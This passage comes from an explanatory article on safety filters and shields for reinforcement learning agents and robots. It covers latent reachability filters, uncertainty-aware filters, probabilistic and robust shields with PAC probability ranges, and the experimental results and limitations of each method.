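where z′ is the next latent state after action a. Roughly speaking, V is the lowest score the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the robot is going to fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter simulates one step and computes V for the result. If V is above a small positive threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a safety policy, which chooses actions to keep V high, takes over.

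Computing V exactly is infeasible when the latent state has hundreds of numbers, so a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates it inside the model. To measure how much accuracy is lost, Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated car for which they could compute the exact answer. They tested 250 starting points from which the car could avoid an obstacle. The safety policy that worked from images avoided it from 240 of them, and one with access to the true state avoided it from 246.

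They then tested a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one example, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier recognised a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced violations from 36 to 20 percent of runs, and the arm completed the task safely in the other 80 percent. A filter based on a more conventional safety critic, which estimates the risk of a violation, did worse. With a risk threshold of 0.1, it had violations in 28 percent of runs. A threshold of 0.05 lowered this to 22 percent, but the arm failed to finish the task in 70 percent of runs.

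The same method worked on a real arm that lifted an open bag of sweets. Nobody had to write down the physics of a soft bag, because the model learned from 1,300 recorded attempts. These included 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled, and people labelled the failures by hand. The filter made spills 63.6 percent less frequent when it supervised a policy that had learned an unsafe grip. About a quarter of the 15 runs still ended in a spill, though nearly all were small. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would provide assurance only with respect to the training data.

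### Unfamiliar situations and hidden hazards

A latent model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data, and its errors can make dangerous actions look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. The model's training data contained no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model simulated driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere on the map, so a filter that relies on this prediction lets the car drive on.

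Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several additional networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where training data are plentiful, so strong disagreement suggests that the model's prediction is unreliable. UNISafe treats any step where disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure, and the reachability analysis then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

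Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates it on recorded runs kept out of training. This guarantees that, in new runs that resemble the training data, the filter will rarely flag a familiar step as unfamiliar. The guarantee does not limit how many dangerous steps the filter misses.

In a simulated task in which an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, 41 percent of 1,000 runs failed without a filter, compared with 30 percent with the earlier latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode about 38 percent of actions, while the earlier filter overrode about 7 percent. The share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1 to 8 percent. Seo and colleagues say that UNISafe does not formally guarantee zero failures, and that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

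Disagreement among the networks is also unlikely to reveal a hazard that doesn't show up in the images. If a hot pan and a cold one look identical, and nothing in earlier images distinguishes them, all the networks will make much the same prediction for both. Adding a temperature sensor would help in a way that more images of pans would not.

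## What can Jansen's shields guarantee when the model has to be learned?

Jansen's shields can work with a partly learned model if engineers know every transition that can occur. The probabilities of those transitions can then be learned from data. With enough data, such a shield permits, with a chosen high probability, only actions after which the agent can still keep its risk below a limit. This guarantee does not cap the agent's total risk. By default, the method that Jansen and his co-authors published in August 2026 does not meet the conditions for the guarantee.

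### Computing a shield from a known model

The November 2025 overview by Könighofer and colleagues describes two kinds of shield. An absolute shield ignores probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent. An algorithm computes it by starting with a list of the states that the designer marked unsafe. It then repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a state already on the list. When no more states qualify, the list is complete, and the shield blocks every action that could lead to a state on it. In the drone example, cell 4A joins the list in the first round because the drone can only fly north or east in this part of the example, and the wind can blow it into the building at 5B either way. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

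A probabilistic shield tolerates a small risk. For each state s, an algorithm computes the lowest risk the agent can achieve over the next h steps:

x(s, h) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · x(s′, h − 1)

Here x is 1 in every unsafe state, and 0 in every other state when no steps remain. The shield permits an action if the risk after it is at most ε, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The designer might set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Without a finite horizon, the shield would be almost as strict as an absolute one, because even a very unlikely accident becomes nearly certain over unlimited time.

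Both calculations use only the model. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield lets the agent enter it. Könighofer and colleagues therefore describe the guarantees as "always relative to the world model". For the same reason, a shield cannot correct a vision system's mistakes.

### Small risks that add up

A probabilistic shield can fail to enforce its limit even with a perfect model. Könighofer and colleagues show this with an agent that takes four steps and must keep its total chance of failure within 0.1. At each step it can choose a safe action or a risky one that fails with probability 0.1, so it can take the risky action only once and stay within the limit. But the shield checks only whether the agent can stay within the limit from its current state onwards. If the first risky action succeeds, the risk already taken no longer counts, and the shield permits another.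 An agent that takes the risky action every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

The overview defends this design as the most practical of three options. A shield could also count risks the agent has already taken, but this is hard to compute and restricts the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. The third option is to forbid the risky action altogether, which in many tasks would leave the agent with no permitted action.

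Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a task in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe policy. In one such task, the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room dies half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always dies. When the agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the other. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but permitting it in both rooms would allow a policy that exceeds the limit.

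Heck and colleagues keep the limit on total risk and accept some interference with the agent's choices. Their shield at first permits only the safest actions. It then adds permissions one at a time, each for a particular choice after a particular history, and rejects any that would push the worst-case total risk over the limit. In the four-step example, it can permit a risky action if the agent has not taken one before.

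They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety. Without a shield, it crashed with probability 0.24, above the limit of 0.2. A simpler shield, which compares each action's risk with the safest action's, allowed every action. The new shield, built up while the drone was operating, reduced the risk to 0.16 and permitted 54 percent of the drone's choices. A shield that allowed only the safest actions removed the risk but permitted 21 percent. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole MDP, including every probability.

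### When the agent cannot observe its state

The shield that Carr and colleagues designed for partial observability tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent could currently be in. After each action, it collects every state the agent could have reached from the old set and removes those that do not fit the new observation. It permits an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy could still avoid every bad state with certainty. Their partial model can omit the transition probabilities because this certainty depends only on which transitions are possible.

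If the shield must also keep the goal within reach, the partial model has to match the real transitions exactly. An extra transition could make the goal seem reachable by a route that does not exist.

They tested the shield on six small grid tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether its current cell is a trap or the exit. An agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 with one. Across all six tasks, an agent that learned without a shield had an average of 3,153 violations in 5,000 training episodes and 1,023 in tests afterwards. With the shield, it had none in either. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield did not make it safe.

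The agents also retained some of what they learned under the shield. When Carr and colleagues phased the shield out after 1,000 episodes, the agents committed 27 violations in the rest of training and 5 afterwards. Switching it off suddenly led to 1,867 and 502.

The number of possible belief supports grows exponentially with the number of states. One of the six tasks has 270 states, so it has 2²⁷⁰ − 1 possible supports, a number with 82 digits. Carr and colleagues used a logic solver that doesn't have to list them all and computed each shield within a few minutes. Larger tasks need another approach, so in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into parts, such as the quadrants of a grid, and compute a small shield for each. This handles environments about a hundred times larger than earlier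 methods could, but someone still has to supply the transition graph.

### Estimating the probabilities from data

An absolute shield is often too strict, and a probabilistic one needs probabilities that engineers rarely know. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use a fixed set of recorded experience to estimate a range for each transition probability, producing an interval MDP. They assume that the designer knows the transition graph and which states are unsafe.

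To find the range, they take the observed frequency and use Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin on either side:

η = √( ln(2/δₜ) / (2N) )

N is the number of times that action was taken in that state in the data, and δₜ is the accepted probability that this one range misses the true value. Suppose an action has led to an accident in 10 percent of attempts, and δₜ is 0.001. After 100 attempts the range is about 0 to 29 percent, and after 1,000 it is about 4 to 16 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as much data.

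The shield then computes each action's risk using the least favourable probabilities in the ranges. If the limit were 20 percent, the shield would block this action after 100 attempts, because the risk could be as high as 29 percent, but permit it after 1,000.

To get a guarantee about the whole model, Galesloot and colleagues divide an overall error probability δ among all the transitions. Covering 100 times as many transitions in the example, with a δₜ of 0.00001, requires only about 60 percent more observations of each action for the same margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true probabilities then lie within their ranges, and every action the shield permits leaves the agent a way to keep its future risk within the limit. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. In their experiments δ was 0.1, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90 percent.

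The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the limit. If a state has none, the shield falls back on the actions closest to the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies. Galesloot and colleagues also ignore risks the agent has already taken, so it could exceed the limit as in the four-step example.

They tested the shield on four tasks, with 1,000 runs each. The largest was a version of Pacman with 118,000 states, where the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better on average than the full set of unshielded runs. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, agents with little data failed to reach the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded agents learned to avoid the holes while the unshielded ones fell in.

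### A shield that changes as data arrive

Learning from recorded experience doesn't solve the problem of collecting that experience safely. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, again including Jansen, let the agent collect the data while it learns. They too assume that the graph of possible transitions is known but their probabilities are not. The agent records every transition, and after every 1,000 episodes an algorithm updates the probability ranges and computes a new shield from them. By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can still keep its risk over the next 100 steps to 5 percent or less. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

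Their formula for the PAC margin lacks the square root. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they cite Hoeffding's inequality, and the May paper by Galesloot and Jansen includes the root. In the example above, the printed formula would give a range of about 6 to 14 percent after 100 attempts. If the true risk were 10 percent, a range calculated this way would miss it about a quarter of the time instead of at most once in a thousand.

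Instead of this formula, the default method uses linearly updating intervals (LUI), which need less data but have no PAC guarantee. LUI treats a starting range as if it were worth 5 to 10 earlier observations in these tests, and averages it with the new data. If the starting range is 0 to 100 percent, 100 accidents in 1,000 attempts narrow it to between 9.9 and 10.9 percent. Chance can easily shift the observed frequency by a percentage point in a sample of this size, so the true risk may well lie outside the range. LUI does converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition often enough.

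Three other features weaken protection during training, even with PAC ranges:

- **No data at the start.** In the first 1,000 episodes almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly uses its fallback rule. When all actions look equally bad, this rule permits all of them.
- **Random exploration.** In 5 percent of its steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. In a 100-step episode this happens five times on average.
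- **Repeated updates.** The method divides δ among the transitions but not among the successive shields, so the chance that at least one of them rests on a wrong range can be larger than δ.

Brorholt and colleagues let exploration bypass the shield because a cautious shield cannot distinguish dangerous actions from ones the agent has hardly tried. When they restricted exploration to actions the shield permitted, the agent tended to stop trying new ones once the shield had found an acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, it missed better routes as a result.

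The environments had between 202 and 2,000 states, and Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. In the smallest environment, called crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one that gives more reward, then has to follow its choice for 100 steps. Without a shield, 40.1 percent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With the default shield, none were, but the policy received about half as much reward.

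This result depends on how far ahead the shield looks. The table shows the effect on crossroads and on gravity, where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in.

| Look-ahead in steps | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
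| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield did not help on crossroads. The danger presumably comes late on the road, because a constant risk that added up to 40 percent over 100 steps would exceed the 5 percent limit within about 11 steps. By the time the danger is within the shield's look-ahead, the agent can no longer turn back. A longer look-ahead solves this problem, but on gravity it also took away most of the agent's reward.

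The shield did less well in the aircraft environment, where the agent has to avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, despite the 5 percent limit. The other plane's behaviour takes a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly used its fallback rule. Brorholt and colleagues also found that the shield's caution can keep the agent on a mediocre route in this environment when a safer one exists. The agent tries a familiar route more often, which narrows the ranges along it and makes it look safer than the alternatives.

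### Limiting the total risk

A team without Jansen has combined learned ranges with a limit on total risk. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues start each run by giving the agent a violation budget equal to the total risk it may take, where a failure uses up a budget of 1. With every choice, the agent must divide its remaining budget among the states that could follow. The expected budget after the step must not exceed the budget before it, even with the least favourable probabilities.

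In the four-step example, the agent starts with a risk budget of 0.1. If it takes the risky action, it fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise continues with a budget b, so the rule requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.1. This means b must be 0, and the shield blocks the risky action from then on. If the agent takes the safe action instead, it keeps the full 0.1 for later.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy the shield permits keeps its total risk within the limit, during learning and afterwards. In their experiments, the ranges were correct with at least 95 percent probability. Their guarantee is stronger than what either of Jansen's 2026 papers provides.

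It requires much more access to the environment, though. Before the agent starts learning, every action has to be simulated in every state, between 10 and 20,000 times each in the experiments. With too few samples, the estimated probability ranges on one version of Pacman were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Shields that used the observed frequencies without a margin were available immediately and often earned more reward, but they frequently broke the limit when samples were scarce. The robust shields met it in all the reported tests. Each test had only 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, so the theorem is better evidence than the measured success rates.

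The method also works without a known transition graph if the designer can give a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Without that minimum, no number of samples can rule out a transition that has never occurred. To have a 99.9 percent chance of observing a skid that happens once in 100 attempts, the simulator has to run the action 688 times. For a skid that happens once in a million attempts, it has to run the action about 6.9 million times.
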